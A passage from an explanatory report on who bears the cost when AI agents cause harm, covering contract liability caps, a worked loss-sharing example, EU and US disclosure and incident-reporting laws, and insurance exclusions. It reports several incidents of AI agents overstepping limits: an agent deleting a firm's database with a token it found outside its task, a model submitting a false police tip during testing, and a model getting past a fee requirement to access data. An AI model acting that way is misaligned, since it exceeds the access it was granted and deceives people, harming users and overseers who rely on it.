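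The firm could instead sue its supplier for breach of contract, but other terms would restrict that claim. The supplier has typically disclaimed any promise that the agent is accurate and excluded liability for lost profits, lost data and other indirect losses, which a faulty agent is most likely to cause. The liability cap limits whatever remains, and Clifford Chance points out that the loss can easily be much larger than a subscription fee.

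Clifford Chance sells advice on such contracts, and its article includes no cases or figures. But the published terms support its main point, since none of the four suppliers promises to cover a claim over an agent's ordinary mistakes. The exclusions may not always apply. The contract's wording and governing law determine whether compensation that a firm pays its own customers counts as an indirect loss. Some countries also forbid suppliers from excluding liability for certain harms, such as death or injury caused by negligence.

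Clifford Chance also notes that many contracts give the customer no right to see the agent's logs, suspend the agent at once or get the supplier's help with an investigation. Without the logs, a clinic may be unable to explain to the driver, or to a court, why her booking disappeared, and it would find it hard to show that the vendor was at fault.

### What buyers ask for, and what suppliers offer instead

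Clifford Chance advises buyers of expensive or custom-built agents to push for wider indemnities, higher liability caps, AI-specific warranties, better cover for the losses that matter most, and rights to audit the agent and get explanations. Buyers of off-the-shelf products may get none of these, and a better split of liability often means a higher price. The firm expects suppliers to promise more as agents spread, as they did when businesses began renting software over the internet.

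This is advice on what to request, and nobody seems to have published figures on how often suppliers agree. A few contracts show that suppliers vary their terms. Railway, which hosted PocketOS's database, says in its own summary that its *Enterprise Customer Agreement* has mutual indemnities for "third-party damages" as well as intellectual property claims. That could include harm by an agent, although the customer makes Railway the same kind of promise. Railway's *Terms of Service*, for ordinary customers, list only the customer's duty to defend Railway.

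The US government also has better terms than other buyers. In an agreement approved on 30 April 2026, OpenAI dropped the requirement that the customer indemnify it and agreed that the liability cap would not apply to death or injury caused by its negligence. Other buyers may not be able to get the same terms, because the federal law that generally bars agencies from promising to cover unlimited losses does not apply to private firms.

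Most buyers get tools for controlling and reviewing an AI agent's work rather than a promise that the supplier will pay for its mistakes. In *Updates to Legal Terms* (2026), Vercel says customers should pay for mistakes by its own AI because their settings and permissions determine what it may do. It adds that AI can make mistakes, so customers should check its work. Vercel offers settings to restrict the AI and activity logs to review what happened. If another company's agent runs up a large bill, the customer must pay that too, because Vercel cannot tell afterwards what the customer knew.

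Vercel has a point, since a supplier that paid for every mistake would also pay when customers had given an agent far too much access. Permission settings can prevent harm if the customer understands them, but PocketOS did not understand them when it created a token that could delete its database. A log helps only after the harm is done, and PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, too quickly for anyone to read a log and stop the agent.

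### How little of a $200,000 loss moves

In a hypothetical case, a car rental company pays a software supplier $1,000 a month to store its bookings. The supplier's programmers use a coding agent that costs $400 a month. The agent deletes the bookings, and the rental company loses $200,000. Of this, $120,000 is lost profit, $50,000 is compensation to renters who found no car, and $30,000 is overtime.

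The supplier's contract with the user caps the supplier's liability at 12 months' fees, or $12,000. The supplier's contract with the agent vendor caps the vendor's liability at six months' fees, or $2,400. If each company recovers the maximum, and the vendor gets nothing from its model provider, they share the loss as follows.

| Company | Loss or payment | Recovers | Bears in the end | Share of the loss |
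|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rental company | $200,000 | $12,000 | $188,000 | 94% |
| Software supplier | $12,000 | $2,400 | $9,600 | 4.8% |
| Agent vendor | $2,400 | $0 | $2,400 | 1.2% |

If the supplier had turned on automatic execution under terms like Cursor's, it would probably recover nothing from the vendor and bear the full $12,000. The exclusion of lost profits makes no difference here because the overtime alone exceeds the cap. It matters more for small losses. If the rental company had lost only $10,000, including $7,000 of profit, the exclusion would cut its claim to $3,000, even though the full $10,000 would fall within the cap.

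The vendor's share shrinks further if the supplier serves many rental companies. Suppose the agent deletes the bookings of 100 such companies at once, and each loses $200,000. The supplier owes up to $1.2 million, since each customer has its own cap. But the cap in the supplier's contract with the vendor covers all claims together, so the supplier still recovers only $2,400. The vendor bears about 0.01 per cent of the $20 million loss, and the supplier may go bankrupt.

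A renter who had to pay $250 extra for a last-minute car can claim that amount from the rental company, subject to the rental contract and consumer law. She never agreed to the liability caps in the contracts further up the supply chain, so they do not reduce her claim. If she sued the supplier or the vendor instead, she would probably fail because she lost only money.

The rental company would therefore bear the cost of her claim itself, because it has already recovered all it can. If twice as many renters claimed, the rental company would lose $250,000, and the supplier and the vendor would pay nothing more. Stronger rights for renters would give the rental company a reason to keep its own copy of the bookings or look for a more careful supplier, but would do little to change how anyone builds the agent.

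### What a contract cannot do

A contract cannot take away the rights of people who did not sign it. The American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz notes that an agreement between a business and its vendor does not bind consumers or regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). The firm adds that courts may look closely at a disclaimer by a company that in practice designed or controlled the agent.

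Job applicants alleged that an AI screening tool from Workday, which sells recruitment software, discriminated against them. A court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers using the tool. PYMNTS describes this as a way for a vendor to become directly liable. If the applicants win, they can collect from Workday regardless of its contracts with employers, though those contracts may determine who ultimately pays.

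Some rights remain even between people who signed a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 American states have adopted, lets a person undo certain automated transactions if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct an error. Stern and Greenwood apply it to a shopping agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one, and explain that a seller of agents cannot disclaim this right. However, the Act refers to an individual's own mistake in dealing with another party's electronic system, so it may not cover an agent's mistake. Stern and Greenwood call the rules "largely untested".

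An indemnity is also worth only what the company that gives it can pay. If a model provider demands unlimited cover from a small, judgment-proof vendor, the provider may still end up paying most of a large claim. (Insurance can make such a promise worth more.)

An indemnity makes agents safer only if it moves the loss to a company that can prevent it. Suppose the agent vendor has 1,000 customers, all software suppliers like the one above. Each year the agent causes two losses of $200,000 each, both to rental companies. The vendor could spend $50,000 a year to make its agent ask a person before deleting anything, which would prevent one of the two losses.

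The step is worth taking because it costs $50,000 and saves $200,000. But the vendor would save only $2,400 in payments, and the supplier that avoided a loss would save $9,600. Their combined saving of $12,000 is less than the cost of the step, so liability would give them no reason to pay for it, even if they negotiated perfectly. The remaining $188,000 goes to a rental company that has no contract with the vendor. The rental company could offer its supplier a higher price for safer software, but only if it knew about the agent and could check that the safeguard worked.

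If suppliers had to cover rental companies' losses in full, the vendor could sell suppliers the confirmation step for more than it cost, even if the vendor were not liable itself. This fits Tsoy's finding that moving liability between a provider and its customers changes only the fees, though that finding assumes the firms in the market already bear the loss. An indemnity from the rental company to the supplier would have the opposite effect, because it would leave the whole loss with a company that cannot change the agent.

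### The case for caps

Liability caps keep agents cheap and let small companies sell them. Cursor tells its customers that it would not offer the service on these terms without its cap, and Anthropic calls its limits an essential basis of the bargain. The arithmetic partly supports this argument, though suppliers have an obvious interest in making it.

The vendor in the example charges $4,800 a year, so 1,000 customers bring in $4.8 million. Covering two losses of $200,000 each would cost $400 per customer, or about 8 per cent of the price, which many customers could accept. The greater danger is that a single faulty update causes losses of that size for 50 customers at once. Full liability would then cost the vendor $10 million, more than two years of its revenue. A large technology company could survive that but a small vendor could not, so unlimited liability might leave the market to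 a few large firms.

Liability caps also reflect what each side knows. A bank and a hobbyist may pay the same subscription, but an error that wastes the hobbyist's afternoon could cost the bank millions. If the vendor had to cover both in full at one price, the hobbyist would help to pay for the bank's risk. The bank knows how much it stands to lose and can keep backups, restrict the agent or buy insurance. A cap gives it good reason to do so, whereas full compensation from the vendor might make it careless.

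All of this assumes that the customer who accepts the cap will bear the loss. But the software supplier in the example accepted the vendor's cap in return for a cheaper agent, then used its own cap to leave 94 per cent of the damage with the rental company. A cap based on fees also does not reflect how much harm the vendor could have prevented. The vendor could keep most of the benefits of a cap while accepting a higher limit for deletions that no person approved. A limit of $50,000 per loss would add at most $100 to each customer's bill in a typical year, about 2 per cent of the price. A faulty update that hit 50 customers would cost the vendor $2.5 million, which is still serious but is about half a year's revenue instead of two years' revenue.

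## Must people be told that an agent is involved?

The rental company in the last example could have kept its own copy of the bookings, but it had little reason to unless it knew that its software supplier let an AI agent work near the originals. Several laws now require companies to disclose their use of AI. Most apply at the start of a conversation, when a person may not realise she is dealing with a machine. Others apply after an accident, but they usually require the company to tell a government office instead of the person it harmed.

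### Notice before: the European rule

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph requires the "provider" of an AI system meant to interact directly with people to design it so that they learn, clearly and by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI. A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it to use under its own name. For the clinic's booking agent, the provider is normally the vendor. The clinic has this duty only if it builds its own agent or commissions one.

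The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July, postponed large parts of the Act but not this duty. It also postponed the separate duty to mark AI-generated content, but only for systems already on the market and only until 2 December 2026.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an agent that makes bookings, handles letters or buys things should disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. If the vendor can't predict whom the agent will meet, it should build the agent to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The court might reject the duty to name the business behind the agent, because Article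 50(1) mentions only the fact that the system is an AI.

According to the guidelines, a line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a general statement that a website uses AI. The clinic's disclosure on the twelfth page of its terms would therefore fail. No notice is needed if the use of AI is obvious, but the Commission limits this exception to cases where an average person would have almost no doubt. Another exception covers systems that the law authorises for investigating crime. The duty also doesn't apply when an employee properly reviews and sends what the AI wrote.

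The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). Anyone affected can complain to the authorities, but Article 50 gives no right to compensation to a person who was not told.

### Notice before: three American states

American state laws are narrower. California's SB 1001 prohibits using a bot to deceive someone on purpose in order to sell something or influence a vote, so a clinic that never mentions its agent probably doesn't break it. Utah's law requires most businesses to disclose their AI only to customers who ask, so it mainly helps people who are already suspicious. Maine's law is closer to the European one because it depends on whether a reasonable consumer might be misled, whatever the business intended.

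| Law | Who must disclose | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1), since August 2026 | The company that supplies the AI system | By the first interaction, unless the AI is obvious | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California, SB 1001, since July 2019 | Anyone using a bot on a public website or app | If they would otherwise be knowingly deceiving someone over a sale or a vote | None of its own; up to $2,500 per violation under the state's unfair competition law |
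| Utah, 2024 law as amended in 2025 | Businesses dealing with consumers; members of licensed professions | When a consumer clearly asks; for licensed professions, at the start of high-risk interactions, such as medical advice | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| Maine, since September 2025 | Businesses dealing with consumers | If a reasonable consumer could take the AI for a human | Up to $10,000 per intentional violation; consumers who lose money can also sue |

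Another California law, AB 3030, has applied to health care since January 2025. Clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their health must say so and explain how to reach a human. But the law doesn't cover administrative matters, such as appointment scheduling. So if the clinic used its booking agent in California, this law would not require it to tell patients, even though a lost appointment can cost a patient a week's pay.

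### People the agent never talks to

All these laws protect people who communicate with an AI. In the clinic's case, that includes the patient who texted to cancel. At least in Europe, he would learn that he was texting an AI, but he lost nothing.

The driver lost her appointment because the agent changed a record without talking to her first. The guidelines exclude from the rule exchanges between AI systems whose output is not meant to reach a person, as well as back-office decision tools. She would have had a notice if she had booked through the agent months earlier, but if she had booked with a receptionist before the clinic bought the agent, nobody would have had to tell her about the change. The grocer would get no notice either way, nor would the people who rented cars through PocketOS's customers.

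The man with the phone does better. The agent called him, so under the European guidelines it should have said that it was an AI calling for the clinic. He could then have rung the clinic after the first call and stopped the other twenty-nine. Knowing the name of the business matters much more to him than knowing that the caller is a machine.

The AI Act has one rule for people affected by an AI they don't see. Under Article 26(11), a business that uses a high-risk system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring, but managing an appointment book would probably not qualify. The 2026 amendments postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for these high-risk uses.

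### Callers who sued because nobody told them

In California, callers have tried to challenge hidden AI under a 1967 law against wiretapping, the state's Invasion of Privacy Act. It generally requires everyone on a call to consent before an outsider may listen. A caller can claim $5,000 per violation without proving any loss.

In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned companies such as Verizon and Home Depot said that Google's AI for call centres had listened to and transcribed their conversations without their knowledge. Google replied that it was only a tool of the companies being called, like a tape recorder. In February 2025 a federal judge let the case continue. She held that Google counted as an outsider if it was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its AI models, and that the callers did not have to show it had done so. Other judges have asked whether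 the AI supplier actually used the data, which is much harder for a caller to find out.

*Taylor v. ConverseNow* is closer to the clinic's situation. A woman phoned a Domino's restaurant to order pizza and gave her name, address and card details to an AI assistant that ConverseNow supplied. In August 2025 another federal judge in California let her wiretapping claims go ahead. Neither ruling decided whether the company had broken the law.

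These cases could give businesses a strong reason to disclose. At $5,000 a call, a business that took 1,000 calls without disclosure could owe $5 million, even if it got every order right. But the law compensates people for being overheard, not for an agent's mistakes, so the driver could not use it to recover her earnings.

### Notice after: the false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open cases. The model filled in the form for a real murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the model's message: "I recall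 seeing someone matching the description in the area." The model left the fields for a name and contact details blank.

CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October. That was 81 days after the tip, closer to three months than the two months some accounts give. The police had not known about the tip, but found it in their records. The website had marked it as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to them.

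The tip therefore did no known harm. If it had reached a detective, the people at risk would have been the victim's family and anyone who matched the description. Someone questioned because of it would have had no way to discover that the witness did not exist. The police would have had trouble discovering this too, since an anonymous tip from an AI looks like one from a person. An 81-day delay would matter a great deal in such a case.

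How much a faster reporting rule would have helped depends on what caused the delay. If Anthropic found the tip only in early October, a deadline that runs from discovery would have changed nothing, and closer monitoring of its tests would have helped more.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the call to the police, describes other cases, including one in which Claude got past a token or fee requirement for accessing data. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House, but did not name the organisations in its report, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These reasons are understandable, but without the names, people who use those organisations' websites depend on the organisations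 to tell them if anything affected them.

### The White House demand

On the day Anthropic published its report, a new federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force said, "Companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models," and warned that it would not tolerate delay. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes the threatened consequences as unspecified.

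The task force's statement probably has little legal force by itself, because a duty to report must come from a statute or from a regulation that a statute authorises. The demand, as Eastland quotes it, cites neither, and it doesn't define an incident or specify whom a company must tell. Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for the federal government to hold anyone accountable for what agents do.

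Companies may comply anyway. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand, and a company that sells to the government or needs its goodwill has good reason to report early. But that pressure applies mostly to a few large AI developers, and the task force is unlikely to contact a clinic whose agent deletes a booking.

### Who gets the report

Binding duties to report AI incidents do exist in Europe and California. They cover serious accidents, and the reports go to officials.

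| Duty | Who reports to whom | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days |
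| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

Under Article 55, a serious cybersecurity breach must be reported within five days and a death within ten, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The deadlines for Article 73 come from the law firm Jones Walker.

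The European Union's *Article 73* took effect on 2 August 2026, but it seems to apply to almost nothing yet. Amendments postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Once those rules apply, a business that uses a high-risk system and notices a serious incident will have to tell the provider immediately. In draft guidance from 2025, "immediately" means within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

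SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The false tip in Philadelphia and the PocketOS deletion would both fall far below that threshold.

Neither the AI Act's reporting rules nor SB 53 requires anyone to tell the victim, which follows from the rules' purpose. In its draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) describes Article 73 as partly intended to let authorities take timely corrective measures. Such reports can protect other people if the authority acts on them, but they do not help someone who has already been harmed to claim compensation.

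In the United States, Trout and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of severe AI incidents, modelled on the rules for cyberattacks on publicly traded companies. Those companies must publish a notice within four business days of deciding that an attack is material, meaning important to investors. A victim could read such a notice. But investors would hardly care about a thousand lost appointments at a large company, so the company would not have to disclose them.

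Data protection law comes closest to what a victim needs. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a security failure that destroys or alters personal data counts as a breach, even if nobody stole the data. A supplier that holds the data for another business must tell that business without undue delay. The business must then tell the people concerned if the risk to them is high. If PocketOS had served European customers, it would probably have had to inform the rental businesses, but a missing car reservation might not be serious enough to require those businesses to tell the renters.

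### What a person can do with a notice

A notice that an agent is involved makes a victim more likely to trace harm to the right firm, so the firm expects to pay for more of the harm. Apart from this effect, the notice protects only people who can act on it.

Suppose the driver would lose $1,000 if her appointment disappeared, and calling to confirm it takes time she values at $1. If the agent loses one booking in 200, her expected loss is $5 and she should call. If it loses one in 2,000, her expected loss is 50 cents and the call isn't worth making. So she needs to know the agent's error rate, which none of these laws requires anyone to disclose. She would also need the receptionist's error rate. If receptionists lose one booking in 100, she should have been confirming her appointments all along, and she is worse off if a notice leads her to switch to a clinic without an agent.

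Notices also become less useful as agents spread. The European Commission warns of "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing a message they see everywhere. Once every clinic in town uses an agent, a patient who objects has nowhere else to go. She can still call to confirm, though, and that is probably the most useful advice a notice could include.

Notice after an accident is useful to more people because it helps even those who had no choice about the agent's use. If the clinic had texted the driver on the evening of the deletion, she could have taken another slot that week and kept her licence. By the next day, she would already have made the journey for nothing. If she had then warned the grocer, he could have found another carrier. When losses grow by the day, prompt notice can help more than a compensation claim that takes months.

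### What disclosure costs the firm

If customers dislike dealing with AI, businesses have a reason not to disclose that they use it. The best-known evidence comes from an old study, *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019), in which more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company were randomly assigned to receive sales calls from either a chatbot or a human. When customers did not know it was a chatbot, it sold as much as experienced staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When it identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7 per cent.

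The loss was smaller when the chatbot waited until later in the call to say what it was, but Article 50 now rules that out in Europe. The customers had far less experience of AI than people have today, and they were hearing a sales pitch they hadn't asked for, which is easy to refuse. A patient who wants an appointment is less likely to hang up.

In an experiment published in 2025, most job applicants accepted an interviewer they knew was an AI. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment company hiring customer service staff in the Philippines and randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Of those given a choice, 78 per cent picked the AI. About 5 per cent of the AI interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to it. Applicants who had the AI interviewer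 were 12 per cent more likely to get a job offer, although human recruiters made the decisions in every group.

The experiment had no group that talked to the AI without knowing it was an AI, so it does not measure the effect of disclosure. People who need a job may also put up with more than customers would. Still, a refusal rate of 5 per cent is far smaller than the loss of sales in 2019.

Disclosure can also damage trust in the person or firm that makes it. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants judged people and organisations that either did or did not disclose their use of AI. Those who disclosed it were trusted less in every experiment. For instance, students trusted a professor who admitted to grading with AI about 16 per cent less. Compulsory disclosure lowered trust too, but trust fell further when someone else exposed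 the use of AI.

A firm that expects people to find out about its agent should therefore disclose it, but a firm whose agent is unlikely to be noticed has little to gain from doing so. Voluntary disclosure is therefore likely to miss the people who most need a notice, because they would never find out on their own. Compulsory notice at least stops firms from taking customers from competitors by hiding their use of agents. It won't remove the loss of trust, and some customers may refuse an agent that would have served them better than the staff.

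### Does a notice count as consent?

In the wiretapping cases, consent is a complete defence. A caller who hears that an outside company's AI is listening and stays on the line has probably consented. A message that says the call may be recorded is weaker evidence of consent, because the caller could reasonably assume that only the company she phoned will hear it.

People who agree to talk to an AI do not thereby accept the risk of its mistakes. In American courts, a firm that wants to defeat a negligence claim by arguing that the claimant accepted the risk generally has to show that she knew about the particular danger and chose to face it. A notice that reads "You are chatting with an AI" does not warn anyone that the AI may delete a stranger's booking. The European Commission's guidelines state that complying with Article 50 does not show that the use of an AI system is lawful.

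A more detailed notice could weaken a claim. Suppose the clinic tells patients that its agent sometimes loses bookings and asks them to confirm the day before. If the driver ignores this and sues for negligence, a court might find her 30 per cent to blame and cut an award of $1,000 to $700. In the few American states where any fault by the claimant defeats the claim, she could get nothing. Moffatt won against Air Canada partly because relying on the chatbot was reasonable. A prominent warning to check its answers would have made that harder to argue.

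A reduction of this kind is fair if the driver could easily have made the call, but unfair if the clinic uses the warning to avoid a cheap repair. An agent that confuses patients with the same surname needs a second check, such as date of birth. The clinic can add that check for every patient at once, whereas a thousand patients would each have to phone. If a court reduced the clinic's liability because of the warning, the clinic would have less reason to add the check.

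The same warning can also count against the clinic, because after telling patients that bookings might be lost, it can hardly argue in court that it could not have foreseen a lost booking.

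## Will insurers pay for harm to others?

If the driver wins her case, an insurer may pay on the clinic's behalf. Businesses usually buy several liability policies, each for a different kind of harm, and insurers wrote most of the standard wordings before AI agents were on sale. A mistake by an agent can therefore fall under two policies or under none.

### Four policies and one lost booking

General liability insurance covers injuries to people, damage to property and some other harms, such as defamation. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions (E&O), covers mistakes in professional work. Technology E&O is the version for companies that sell software and similar products. Cyber insurance covers break-ins and data leaks, but much of the money goes to the policyholder. According to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*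 (2026), the largest part of a cyber claim is commonly the policyholder's own lost business.

Suppose the driver sues both the clinic and the agent vendor for her lost week of work, and each company asks its insurers to pay.

| Policy | Reason to pay | Reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic's general liability | None, unless the missed examination harmed her health | She lost only money |
| Clinic's professional liability | The clinic mishandled a medical appointment | Keeping the appointment book is office work, not a medical service |
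| Vendor's technology E&O | The vendor's product confused two patients | The vendor may owe her nothing, so there is nothing to insure |
| Clinic's cyber policy | A broad wording may cover any misuse of the clinic's system | Nobody broke in, since the agent used the login the clinic gave it |

The general liability insurer can most easily refuse to pay, for much the same reason that the driver would struggle to sue in negligence. The standard American policy form also excludes electronic data from its definition of tangible property, so even a deleted database would not normally count as property damage.

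Most cyber policies require a security event, such as an attack on a server or an employee stealing data, so an insurer can refuse a claim for a deleted record even though it looks like a computer problem. Claims Journal gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to fix weaknesses. The agent exploits one of them, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. The company suffers a serious loss, but there was no conventional hacker and perhaps no unauthorised access at the start.

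The PocketOS deletion would be harder to classify. The agent used a valid token, but the token came from a file unrelated to its task. An insurer could say that nobody broke in, and PocketOS could reply that the agent had no authority to use that token. The answer might depend on how the policy defines a "user". If a user must be an employee or a contractor, an agent's actions may fall outside the policy. After the Hugging Face break-in, a review with input from about 700 heads of corporate security advised them to check this definition in their policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

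A small change in the facts can move a loss from one policy to another. If the clinic's agent had emailed the driver's medical file to the other patient, the cyber insurer would probably pay, because a privacy breach is a standard cyber loss. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* similarly assigns an agent that leaks its login details to cyber insurance, and one that sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person to errors and omissions (E&O) insurance. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, by the law firm Fenwick, says that cover usually depends on the legal nature of the claim, not the technology behind it. If the same agent harms two people, insurance could therefore cover only one of their claims.

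Most policies also have a deductible, the first part of each loss, which the policyholder pays. A week of a driver's earnings could easily fall below it, and the clinic would then pay her out of its own funds. Insurance matters most for claims too large for the policyholder to pay alone.

### From silence to exclusions

None of the clinic's policies mentions AI. Insurers call this silent cover. It can work well for an injured person, because an insurer that covers careless work generally has to pay whether staff or software did the work. Trout and colleagues report that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to agents was in silent cover as of March 2026. This can only be a rough estimate, because many insurers do not ask their customers how they use AI.

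For the same reason, insurers have not charged for the risk. They had a similar problem with hacking about twenty years ago, when ordinary policies turned out to cover data breaches that nobody had priced. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, writes that insurers responded by excluding such losses and selling separate cyber policies, and sees the same pattern unfolding faster with AI.

The exclusions began with the Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. The office drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers base their policies on. It published its generative AI exclusions in July 2025, with a January 2026 edition date. Insurers can choose whether to add them to a policy.

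| Form | What it removes when the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some copyright claims |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under a separate policy for products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text and code. Most of today's agents are built on language models and probably fit that definition, although a policyholder could argue that deleting a booking is an action, not content. Verisk confirmed on 10 July 2026 that it was drafting exclusions specifically for agents, according to CSIS.

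The words "arising out of" also make the exclusions broad. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* describes a builder who uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job. If that estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer could refuse the whole claim. The builder could fight the refusal, since American courts generally read exclusions narrowly and in favour of cover, as Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* notes in its advice to policyholders.

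However, Verisk's forms change almost nothing for the clinic's driver. They remove coverage for injury, property damage and defamation from policies that would not have paid for her lost earnings anyway. They matter more to a visitor injured by an agent-controlled door, or to a company like Wolf River Electric that loses customers over a false statement.

An exclusion by the insurer W. R. Berkley threatens people like the driver more directly, because it is meant for professional liability policies as well as policies that cover company directors. It removes cover for claims based on "any actual or alleged use" of AI by any person or entity. Its definition of AI includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, so an ordinary spam filter could count. Read literally, the exclusion could leave a car rental company without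 cover because a supplier's programmer used a coding agent, even if the company had never used AI itself.

### Permission to exclude is not the same as exclusion

In most American states, insurers have to file new policy forms with a state regulator. According to a widely repeated figure, regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of requests to exclude AI. CSIS traces this figure to a report of 23 April 2026 by The Information, a technology news outlet, about requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers among the applicants, and says Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests.

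Insuraviews, a company that analyses insurance filings, produced a very different count. It found that regulators had approved just over 41 per cent of requests and rejected less than 1 per cent, according to Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, an article from an association of insurance agents. The two counts may be compatible, because regulators had presumably not decided the remaining requests, and some states let an insurer use a form unless the regulator objects in time. Regulators approved about 98 per cent of the requests that Insuraviews recorded as decided. Those who objected complained of overly broad wording, missing definitions and conflicts with new state AI laws.

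An insurer with approval to add the exclusion may never do so. Big “I” describes a filed form as a "back-pocket tool" that underwriters may apply only to risky customers. AIG has obtained the option to exclude generative AI but says it has no current plans to do so. *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed AI exclusions and that not all have put them into effect.

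In the most detailed count, the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found 4,078 state filing records up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force, Rosanes reports. It found exclusions available in every state except Minnesota. The count doesn't measure how many businesses have lost cover, because an insurer that files one form in 40 states presumably adds 40 records, and a form in force may be in every policy that the insurer sells or in none.

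Predictions of how many insurers will use the exclusions vary with what the forecaster sells. A founder of Testudo, which offers replacement cover, expected 95 per cent of insurers to apply them immediately, according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. In July 2026, a Verisk vice-president who helped write the exclusions still did not know how many insurers were adopting them (Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). Insurers may also hold back because customers can switch to a rival with a wider policy. Darryl Smith, a partner at the law firm Clyde & Co, told Insurance News that the 2026 renewals would give the first real indication of how widely insurers would use the exclusions.

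Large claims may lose cover before small ones. Businesses often buy liability insurance in layers, with a basic policy that pays first and an "umbrella" or "excess" policy that pays once the basic one has reached its limit. Insuraviews found that about 40 per cent of the generative AI exclusions were in these upper layers. A firm whose basic policy hasn't changed could therefore still be covered for a $500,000 claim but lose most of its cover for a $5 million one.

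### Insurers that promise to pay

Cyber insurers, by contrast, have generally been clarifying how their policies apply to AI instead of excluding it, Claims Journal found. QBE says its cyber policy still covers losses when an AI event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Beazley says it is developing new cover, and CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026. The brokers who arrange policies also want to keep cover broad. John Doyle, Marsh's chief executive, said that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

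QBE's assurance covers an AI event only if it turns into a conventional cyber incident, and an agent that deletes the wrong booking with a valid login may never cause one. Some insurers are discussing whether a costly decision by an agent that works as designed should count as a "non-cyber event".

Several companies sell affirmative cover, which explicitly insures against AI losses. It comes either as a separate policy or as an addition to an existing one. The table gives limits where they are public.

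| Seller | What triggers payment | Limit per policyholder |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla | AI that performs badly, gives false or inaccurate output, or breaks regulations | Up to $25 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Losses caused by AI agents | Up to $50 million |
| Munich Re (aiSure) | An AI system's accuracy or error rate is worse than the agreed level | – |
| AXA XL (addition to a cyber policy) | Corrupted training data, infringement of usage rights, or breaches of the EU's AI Act | – |
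| Testudo | A claim over AI output, made while the policy is running | – |
| Harbor | Losses that remain after its software has blocked an agent's bad decisions | – |

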